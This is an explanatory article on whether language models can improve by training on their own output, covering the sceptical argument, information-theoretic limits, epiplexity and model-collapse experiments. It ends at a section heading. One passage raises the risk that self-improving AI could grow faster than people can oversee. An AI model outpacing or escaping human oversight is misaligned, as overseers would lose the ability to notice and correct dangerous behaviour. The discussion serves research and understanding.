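# Recursive self-improvement in language models: can a model learn more than its training data contains?

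## What does it mean to say a language model cannot go beyond its training data?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but nobody had a machine on which to try it until large language models were developed. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write prose, code and mathematical proofs. The companies that make them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now use them to help build the next ones.

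A language model gets its abilities mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers conclude that it can only repeat or recombine what that text held, and that a model trained on its own writing therefore learns nothing new. Others think that this limit can be overcome, or that it never existed. The dispute often mixes up two questions, whether a model can produce something new and whether what it produces makes the next model better. The answers can differ, since a model could prove a new theorem without improving as a result. It could also improve a great deal by practising on problems whose answers people have known for centuries.

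### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process, which is called sampling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

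The model's parameters, up to hundreds of billions of numbers, start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the model, often trillions of tokens according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), and adjust the parameters so that the token that really comes next gets more probability. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

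$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

P is the training distribution, which researchers treat the training examples as drawn from. The token at position t is $x_t$, the tokens before it are $x_{<t}$, and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability under parameters θ. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 6.9 if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of P. The formula has no term for truth, so a model lowers its loss by predicting a popular mistake just as it does by predicting a popular fact. This is one reason *Against All Likelihood* (2026) rejects likelihood as a criterion of truth.

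Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a lot but is hard to use. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses, with much the same loss as in pretraining. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. When the aim is to please users, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, the score often comes from a second network trained on thousands of ranked comparisons to predict human preferences. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer, and researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

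### The sceptical argument

Laid out in steps, the case against self-improvement goes like this:

1. Training fits a model to a probability distribution over text that people wrote.
2. Whatever the model then writes is a draw from that fitted distribution.
3. A successor that trains on those draws receives nothing that the first model lacked.
4. So no chain of such steps, however long, yields new knowledge.

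Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that a language model fails at any task that requires extrapolation outside the range of its training examples, causal reasoning that its learned correlations do not encode, or information from after its training cutoff. They tested this on a short circuit with diodes clamping the voltage. They had a model write scripts to generate measurements of the circuit, once from the basic circuit values and once from the full experimental procedure, and compared the results with real readings. The generated data fit Ohm's law far too closely, with a typical discrepancy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with 6 × 10⁻³ ohms in the real data. Even with the full procedure, the model put every point below 0.3 volts and so missed the circuit's nonlinear behaviour.

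That last part is a real failure of physics. But it seems to be weak evidence for a general limit, because the model mainly lacked the measurements, and a physicist who had never touched the circuit could not work out its exact readings by thinking either.

The premises are less solid than they look. "Training data" may mean the finite list of texts that developers collected, or the distribution P behind that list. A model that only memorised the list would do badly on fresh text, so a model that fits P perfectly must also assign sensible probabilities to sentences that were never collected. Premise 1 describes pretraining much better than it describes reinforcement learning, where the target is a score. Premise 3 is strongest for pure imitation, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a formal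 version of it for that case. If something sorts the good draws from the bad before the successor trains on them, the successor is no longer copying the same distribution. Much of the disagreement is about whether the model itself can do that sorting.

The word "new" in the conclusion causes at least as much trouble.

### Four meanings of "new"

In the weakest sense, a language model goes beyond its training data when it writes a sentence that the data doesn't contain. Models do this routinely. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, and a few trillion tokens of training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. No serious sceptic denies that models write new sentences, though loose statements of the argument sometimes seem to imply otherwise.

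A stronger meaning is an answer outside the model's practical reach. It is tempting to express the limit in terms of support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero, and to say that a model cannot leave the support of its training distribution. Taken literally, that is false. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out, an ordinary softmax gives every token some positive probability, and so gives some to every finite text that the generation rules permit. The shortest proof of every provable theorem is already in there, along with every botched version of it. (Developers can switch off the least likely tokens when sampling, but that is a setting, and they can switch them back on.)

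A positive probability can still be too small to be useful. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$. At s = one in a million, a thousand attempts succeed about 0.1% of the time, and a 50% chance of success takes nearly 700,000 attempts. At s = 10⁻³⁰, no computer on Earth could make enough attempts to help. A model's practical reach is the set of outputs it has a useful probability of producing within a realistic number of attempts. The serious sceptical claim is that a model cannot extend this reach by its own efforts. *The Invisible Leash* accepts that training can make a very unlikely answer likely enough to appear in practice without changing the nominal support. The limit of practical reach is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how many attempts someone will pay for.

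*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls the method "a sculptor, not a source", on the grounds that it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Because a softmax gives every possible output a nonzero probability, "never" has to mean "never in the number of attempts it is practical to sample".

"New" can also mean a truth that no person knew. This is less exalted than it sounds: multiply two random forty-digit numbers and the result is almost certainly one. What people care about is truths that somebody wanted and could not get. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, work with a nearby definition, on which a discovery is a true statement absent from the training data. (Nearby only, because an answer can be missing from a model's data and sitting in somebody's notebook.)

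Uzunoglu and colleagues start from an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, which assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model under that assumption has essentially no chance of stating an unseen truth except by luck. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue instead that in a science, the known facts make some unseen statements more plausible than others without settling whether they are true. They call these more plausible statements the frontier. If a fraction γ of the probability that a model places on the frontier falls on true statements, the model should produce γ/(1−γ) discoveries for each falsehood there. That is one discovery for every falsehood at γ = 1/2, and one for every nine falsehoods at γ = 1/10.

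So discoveries and hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods) come from the same region, and a model that produces discoveries will also produce hallucinations. The theory assumes that a frontier exists. This is a mild assumption for any field with regularities, and the experiments give it some support. Uzunoglu and colleagues had models propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects, then counted exact matches with results from after the models' training. The models found some matches, and found more when more of the facts in their training set appeared exactly once.

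In the strongest sense, going beyond the training data means producing a concept that replaces an existing framework. Late nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium, the ether, but an experiment by Albert Michelson failed to find the expected sign of it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* contrasts two responses. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. Albert Einstein started from two principles about uniform motion and the speed of light, and did not need the ether. Both explained Michelson's result, but they used different concepts. This makes such novelty hard to test for, since a benchmark question with a known answer will not detect it.

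Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, means this kind when he claims in *Language models* (2025) that no model trained only on physics from before 1915 could derive relativity. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) calls such a leap from evidence to new axioms a "jump" and reasonably argues that the debate is hard to settle without a shared formal definition of the term. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, guesses that one or two such shifts happen in science each year and credits them with most scientific progress.

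The claim that models cannot found a new physics is therefore consistent with a model having proved a theorem. Practical reach matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a successor is better when it can reliably do things its predecessor could not, whether or not people could already do them.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

"Self-improvement" is at least as ambiguous. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that the terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" group together very different aims. We need to distinguish three activities here.

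A model may revise its own answers, or the instructions and tools around it. The survey's largest category, with 393 papers, covers this, though it also includes some methods that adjust a model's parameters during use. A corrected answer helps with the next task only if something saves it, while rewritten instructions can last. A model may instead train on its own output, which is called self-training, and any gain or damage then persists in its parameters. Chen and colleagues count 340 papers on this and related methods. AI systems may also do AI research, proposing and running the experiments that lead to better systems, which is the subject of 139 papers. Another 318 papers concern the judges and checkers that determine what counts as better, and 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. These counts show little beyond where researchers are active. Chen and colleagues gathered the papers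 by keyword search, added more in areas they thought had too few, and could include company research only if it was published.

Few of the papers describe anything recursive in a strong sense. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly everything they surveyed is bounded. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a weaker criterion that still excludes a chatbot polishing an essay: the system must help to modify itself, keep the modification, and use the revised system for further work and improvement.

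The companies mostly use "recursive self-improvement" to describe AI systems doing AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines it as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that nobody has achieved this yet. OpenAI likewise declines to use the term for agents that complete research tasks lasting several days. Others define it much more broadly. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites two labels from Jack Clark of Anthropic: the "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and the "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories become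 more productive and the gains compound.

The sceptical argument is against self-training, and it is strongest against a closed loop, where the model produces all the examples, targets and judgements. Premise 3 does not apply to an AI system that invents a better training method, tests it and applies it to the same human text, because that system has not trained on its own writing. Showing that self-training fails would therefore not rule out improvement through this kind of research.

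### What is at stake, and who holds what

Whether models can bootstrap beyond their training data matters for catastrophic risk because it affects how fast AI can change. If they cannot, progress stays tied to human data and the pace of experiments, and people have time to notice dangerous behaviour and correct it. If they can, capabilities could grow faster than people can oversee them, and OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

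Kimuya and colleagues think the limit follows from how language models work. Misra thinks models can refine existing conceptual frameworks and connect existing results creatively, but cannot create new frameworks. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* reports the researcher Tom Zahavy's view that models have mastered induction and are getting better at deduction, but cannot make the jump to new axioms. Zenil and colleagues believe that a model imitating itself has no direction in which to improve, but that a loop with an independent test of success can have one. Wu and colleagues find that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Chen and colleagues think self-improvement is about as strong as the signal used to judge it.

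Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", expects returns from using intelligence to create more intelligence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think that AI able to automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through software improvements alone. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from automating the wider economy rather than from research. Anthropic thinks full recursive self-improvement is avoidable but may be close. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calling the whole thing a "hype train".

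## Does information theory rule out learning from one's own output?

Two theorems support the third premise of the sceptical argument, that a successor trained on a model's writing receives nothing the first model lacked. One shows that the best imitator of a model is a copy of it. The other, the data-processing inequality, applies to every training method. Both are correct, but they imply less about real models than sceptics often suppose, because neither accounts for the computation needed to derive an answer from information one already has.

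### Imitation has no direction of improvement

Suppose a model assigns a probability Q(x) to each text x, and a successor R trains on an unlimited supply of texts sampled from Q. The successor's expected loss is the average of −log R(x) over those samples. Since −log R(x) equals −log Q(x) plus log(Q(x)/R(x)), the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log R(x)] = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

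H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text is, and it does not depend on the successor R. KL(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q(x)/R(x)) over texts from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R and Q are identical, so the best successor is Q itself. Zenil and colleagues conclude that pure self-imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve.

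For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 20%. Measured on those answers, an exact copy has a loss of 0.722 bits. A successor that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.786 bits, and one that is always right has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to an answer that appears in a fifth of its training examples. Training by imitation would push either better successor back towards the original.

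Real successors train on finite samples, so they differ from Q by chance. Over many generations, these random errors can lead to model collapse, a loss of diversity or accuracy. But they do not systematically move successors toward right answers.

The identity rules out improvement through one training procedure, and most self-training methods use a different one. If something removes the wrong answers before training, the target distribution contains only right answers, so the best successor is always right. The model may be able to do some of this filtering itself. If a model that is right 80% of the time answers the question three times independently and its successor trains on the majority answer, 89.6% of the training data will be right. The same method hurts a model that starts at 40%, which drops to about 35%.

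### The data-processing inequality

A sceptic who wants to rule out the other procedures too needs a result that does not depend on the objective. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. If the witness tells a friend, who mishears one time in ten, the friend's version carries 0.32 bits. Being far cleverer than the witness would not help the friend, who learns about the coin only through the witness.

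In general, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X is the same whichever of them one counts first, so

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

Once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

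To apply this to self-training, let X be whatever determines which answers are right, and let $Z_t$ be the model's parameters after t rounds. The model generates a dataset $D_t$, and the next model trains on it. The sequence is $X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$, which gives

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

This is the strongest mathematical case against self-training because it assumes so little. It holds even if the model writes its own exercises, grades its own answers and argues with copies of itself for a million rounds. It also holds if the successor is larger or if the process uses random sampling, since random numbers carry no information about X. None of these steps can recover information about the world that the first model's parameters failed to capture, and every careless step can lose more.

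Li and colleagues describe a loop that failed in this way. They were training a model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements. In one variant, the judge had to infer those requirements itself and then learn from its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses never changed. Li and colleagues give no figures for this. They also call collapse "a predicted outcome" of a closed loop, which is too strong if the inequality is the only evidence. The inequality allows information to stay constant forever, and showing that it must fall requires further assumptions about sampling and training errors.

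Li and colleagues themselves think that the argument is too pessimistic on its own, because training on synthetic data so often works. Their explanation is that the successful loops are not closed. If a signal S from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, also influences training, the bound becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The extra term is the information S provides about X beyond what the model's parameters already contain. On this account, sustained improvement requires this term to stay above zero.

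That criterion seems right for measurements of the physical world, but chess is a problem for it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so the results of practice games add zero bits of information for a player who has the rules and unlimited computing power. Taken literally, the criterion implies that practice should not help, yet AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules and no human games, reached superhuman strength by playing itself. A proof checker's verdicts raise the same problem, since they follow from rules that a model may already have in full.

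### A fixed amount of information can still yield more

Mutual information, however, ignores how much computation it takes to use information. For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, so in the theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, someone who knows the product has no uncertainty about its factors. Computing those factors may still take impractically long.

Zenil and colleagues make the point with a search problem. A target is equally likely to be at any of n positions, and the data record what is at every position, so they contain the full log₂ n bits about where it is. A learner can afford to inspect only b of them. With probability b/n it finds the target and has no uncertainty left. Otherwise n − b positions remain, all equally likely. On average the learner gains

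$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits. For n = 8, inspecting no positions yields nothing, inspecting two yields about 1.06 bits, and inspecting four yields 2 bits. Inspecting seven yields all 3, because if the target is not in any of them it must be in the eighth. The data never change, and neither does the ceiling of 3 bits that the data-processing inequality sets.

A model can be in this learner's position with its own parameters and training text. If it solves a problem once through long computation and a successor trains on the result, the successor can give the answer immediately and use its computation on other problems. The successor can then solve more problems in practice, even though no information has been added from outside.

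In an experiment along these lines, Zenil and colleagues took 48 hidden rules for generating binary sequences, revealed the first 16 bits of each sequence, and had a program search for rules that fitted those bits and predict the next 64. Its predictions improved as they let it consider rules with longer descriptions. At the highest length limit, averaging the predictions of every candidate that fitted gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. The comparison with the network is not very fair, because the search drew on a list of 11,250 candidate rules that included the right ones, and the network had no such list. But the improvement within the search can be attributed to the higher limit, since nothing else changed.

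Closed loops of language models also improve, at least for a while. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a small model that writes its own problems and answers from a list of topics, then learns from a version of itself that can see the generated answer. This method beat standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same generated data, and it worked in several subjects. According to the paper, however, the method "can only amplify existing knowledge", and errors the model makes consistently still get into the training data. The model can improve without new knowledge because it can have enough information to answer a question and still usually get it wrong.

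Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, studied a loop in which one model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each question several times, and the most frequent answer was treated as correct. Over 15 rounds with a four-billion-parameter model, accuracy on separate test problems rose until round 4, levelled off, and fell from round 9. They also fitted a small language model to each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. This difference reflects novelty but not necessarily quality, since nonsense would also raise it. By round 3 the difference had fallen to zero, which suggests that the loop had run out of new material before accuracy peaked. The early rise in accuracy counts against reading the data-processing inequality as a bound on accuracy. The later fall is consistent with the inequality, but the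 inequality can't be used to predict when accuracy will fall, or whether it will.

### A preference for simple explanations is no exception

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, the first version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues, Zenil (2026) argued that ordinary statistical learning obeys the inequality but that a learner which favours short programs can escape it, gaining information about the mechanism behind its data even when outside evidence runs out. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, such a learner finds the program "print the even numbers" and so recovers 10 and 12, which it never saw. Zenil attributed the extra information to the preference for short programs.

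The current version drops this claim and holds that the inequality applies to these methods too. This is clearly the better position, because the preference for short programs is the same whatever mechanism produced the data, so it cannot carry information about which one did. The inequality already covers any fixed procedure, including one that tries every program in order of length. Infinitely many programs print 2, 4, 6, 8 and then continue differently. "Print the even numbers" is a good guess, and Zenil and colleagues now treat 10 and 12 as predictions that someone still has to check.

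They also question whether language models have this preference. Solomonoff induction is an ideal but uncomputable prediction method that averages over all programs consistent with the data, giving shorter ones more weight, and some researchers think language models approximate it. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 model checkpoints on sequences of digits, comparing them with a computable stand-in for Solomonoff induction that can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind a simple code based on counting symbols. Within 24 digits, every model had fallen further behind the code than that on its worst sequence, by 4.5 bits for the best model and 128 for the worst. Three of the models later settled at a larger but stable deficit, and some of the other measurements changed when the digits had spaces between them. The test is therefore evidence against the claim that these models already behave like Solomonoff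 induction, but it leaves open whether a neural network could learn to.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

The search example has a known answer and a known cost per step. Real data have neither, so it is harder to say how much a given learner could get out of them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure. They start from data compression. One way to send someone a dataset is to send a program that predicts it, followed by whatever the program fails to predict. Allow only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that makes the whole message shortest:

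$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}$$

Here X is the data, $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit, and |P| is the length of a program in bits. The epiplexity of the data, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the length of the program that minimizes the total message length. The rest of the message, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with the same time limit.

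Pure noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely predicts it as well as any other. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when a long program predicts them so much better than a short one that the bits saved in encoding the data outnumber the extra bits in the program.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the length of the program from the course of training. If $Z_i$ is the i-th training example, $P_i$ the network just before it trains on that example, and $P_M$ the network at the end, the estimate is

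$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

The area between a network's loss curve and the curve's final level estimates how much information the network has absorbed from its data. A network whose loss averages 0.1 bits per token above that level over a billion tokens has absorbed an estimated 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. If the data are noise, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If the data follow a trivial pattern, the loss drops at once and the area is small. The area is large only when the network keeps learning from the data for a long time.

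The estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues have a more rigorous method, which trains a student network on a teacher's samples and adds up the divergence between the two. This method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the figures themselves.

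As with the identity result, a model that trains on plain samples of its own text has nothing to learn, because its expected loss starts at the minimum and the area is zero. But if the model reached an answer only after long reasoning, a successor that must give that answer immediately can start with a high loss and bring it down. This is an inference from the definition, and Finzi and colleagues did not test whether language models improve by training on their own writing.

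### Three paradoxes of information

What they did test is a set of three beliefs that classical information theory appears to support and that machine learning appears to contradict. The belief closest to the sceptical argument is that deterministic processing cannot create information. Finzi and colleagues prove that it can for an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, which no efficient test can tell from true randomness. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Shannon entropy does not rise in the process, since anyone with unlimited time could try every seed. For an efficient observer, the time-bounded entropy rises by more than

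$$n - k - n\,\varepsilon(k) - c$$

where ε(k) becomes negligible as the seed gets longer and c is a constant. Roughly speaking, a 256-bit seed stretched to a million bits looks like a million random bits. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

This creates useless information, because the output has almost no epiplexity and a model could train on it forever without learning anything. To test whether computation can also create structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off, and at each step a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A table of eight bits specifies the whole rule. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran each of three rules for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final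 row from the first.

| Rule | Behaviour | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | The loss fell quickly and stopped | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | The loss did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and took the same computation to run, and in each case the first row determines the last. Shannon's theory does not distinguish between them. But for a model that cannot run the rule 48 times, only rule 54 offers much to learn. So computation can produce learnable structure from a tiny description, though the evidence for this is mostly experimental. The theorem guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very little.

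The order of the data can also affect what a model learns, even though in Shannon's theory learning x and then y yields exactly as much information as learning y and then x. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first makes the task harder, because the model must infer the moves from the position instead of working out the position from the moves. With enough computation, this harder order gave higher epiplexity. After further training, models trained on it were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

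Finzi and colleagues also challenge the remaining belief, that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them. This belief is close to the first premise of the sceptical argument. They quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work out who did it, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer first. Finzi and colleagues built a mathematical version in which a program generated a sequence from a table of probabilities and showed models only part of the table. The models learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence, and their loss reached the theoretical optimum. The generating program contained no method for estimating entries because it had the full table.

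This does not contradict the identity result, because the model whose probabilities match the source still has the lowest possible loss. But a program that computes those probabilities can be longer and more capable than the program that wrote the data. We can therefore infer very little about what a language model must be able to do from the claim that it "only" matches the distribution of human text.

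Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, whether or not that structure is true. A simulator with the wrong law of gravity could produce data as rich in structure as one with the right law, and a model could learn a great deal from it that is false of the real universe. The structure is also not always useful. In the chess experiment it helped with one task and made no difference to the other, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. Epiplexity also depends on the computing budget. When they let a model work through the intermediate steps of rule 54, epiplexity dropped abruptly beyond a certain budget, apparently because the model had learned to run the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program.

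### What needs observation

In principle, computation can supply anything that follows from what a model already has. In mathematics, this includes everything provable from the chosen axioms, with no need for experiments. A proof may be hard to find, and a model may mistake an invalid proof for a valid one, but neither problem is a shortage of information in Shannon's sense. The data-processing inequality therefore does not imply that a closed loop must stop short of new theorems. If it does stop short, the cause must be the amount of computation the search requires or the model's mistakes.

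Contingent facts are different because they could have been otherwise, and the inequality limits what a model can learn about them as strictly as sceptics say. A model can't work out by thought alone whether an untested drug has a rare side effect. If two hypotheses fit all the evidence equally well, a model can work out where they disagree, but it needs an observation to learn which is right.

In practice, a model can learn something about the world without a new experiment. The published record contains many measurements whose combined implications nobody has worked out, and the model can work them out. It can learn at most what the record contains, but that may be far more than it learned on its first pass. A model that rereads the original text with more computation is not in a closed loop, because it is learning from that text rather than from its own output.

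Zenil and colleagues compared the two sources of knowledge. A program began with eight bits from each of 48 hidden sequences and added one more bit in each of 14 cycles. When it added its own predictions as if they were observations, its hypothesis always fitted the evidence it had accepted, but its accuracy on later bits stayed at 54%, barely above chance. When the extra bits came from random positions in the true sequence, accuracy reached 99%. In a third version, the program requested the bit that its leading hypotheses left most uncertain. It identified all 48 rules and needed about five observations on average, compared with about seven when the positions were random. The list of candidates again included the right rules, so the experiment is little guide to how fast real science could go.

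## What happens when models are trained on text they wrote?

A closed loop tends to lose information in practice, though it need not in theory, because each model trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's text. Suppose a model gives a rare phrase a probability of one in a million and writes a million phrases for its successor to train on. The phrase appears once on average, but has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, a successor that learned purely by counting would give it a probability of zero, and no later model could bring it back. After ten generations, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 84%.

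The basic mechanism of model collapse is that rare phrases lose probability to common ones, so later models train on a narrower range of text.

### How quickly diversity shrinks

A simple measure of a model's diversity is the chance that two texts drawn from it independently are different. If the model gives the i-th text a probability $q_i$, that chance is $D = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$.

Now let a successor copy the frequencies it finds in a sample of N texts. Two draws from the successor come from the same training text with probability 1/N, and then they are identical. Otherwise they come from two independent draws by the predecessor, which differ with probability D. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N, and after t generations

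$$\mathbb{E}[D_t] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^t D_0$$

With N = 100, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. With N = one billion, it takes nearly 700 million generations to lose half. Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, in which gene variants disappear from a small population by chance. Some diversity can survive indefinitely if the sample size N grows fast enough. If N starts at 100 and doubles every generation, about 98% of the diversity is never lost.

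Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude from a model of this kind that people could train trillions of language models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That is reassuring about overall diversity, but much less so about rare cases. A phrase that appears about once in the training sample is at risk of being lost in the first generation, however large the sample is. With more text, the phrases at risk are just rarer ones. They may include obscure facts or the usage of a small community, and losing them would barely change an average over all text.

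The counting model overstates how permanently phrases are lost. A real network is very unlikely to produce a lost phrase, but it still can, and it may reconstruct the phrase from related text. But real networks also add errors. If a model can only represent a single bell curve and its data form two separate humps, it will put probability in the gap between them, where there were no data. A collapsing model can therefore start producing nonsense as well as losing variety.

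### The experiments of 2024

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage in the training set, and they trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this process for nine generations.

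The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The model trained on real articles scored 34, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When each generation's text replaced all the previous training data, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation. In one chain of models, a prompt about medieval church towers first produced a muddled passage about architecture, and by the ninth generation it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

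The set-up probably sped up the collapse. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one, so rare text disappeared sooner than it would have with random sampling. In another small experiment, reported in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models* (2024), Herel and Mikolov updated OpenAI's GPT-2 after each passage it wrote. One run ended in pure repetition after 133 updates, and larger versions of GPT-2 tended to collapse sooner.

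In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that new text replaces old, because existing internet text remains available after a model is trained. They trained chains of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, starting from a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which replaced the earlier data in some chains and was added to it in others. Loss on real stories rose with every generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

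Part of that difference could come from the accumulating chains having more data, so the researchers also tried replacing the data with ever larger collections of purely synthetic text. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

They explained the results with a chain of linear models, each fitted to noisy outputs of earlier ones. Let c be the first model's error. Under replacement, every generation adds fresh noise of the same size, so the error after n generations is cn. Under accumulation, the text from generation i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the data when it arrives, and its effect on the squared error shrinks by 1/i². The total is

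$$c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64\,c$$

| Training data for the next model | Result in small language models | Error of the linear model after 100 generations, in multiples of c |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's text only, fixed amount | Loss rises | 100 |
| Latest model's text only, growing amount | Loss rises more slowly | About 5 |
| Original data and all earlier models' text | Loss stays level or falls | 1.63 |

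Accumulation limits the damage in the linear model, but it never takes the error below c. It also worked less well outside language. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) warns that an accumulating chain can end with a worse model than real data alone would have produced. In the language experiment, the "real" children's stories had been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The original data therefore didn't have to be written by people for the chain to stay stable, though it did have to be good and remain in the training mix.

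### Can the share of outside data fall to zero?

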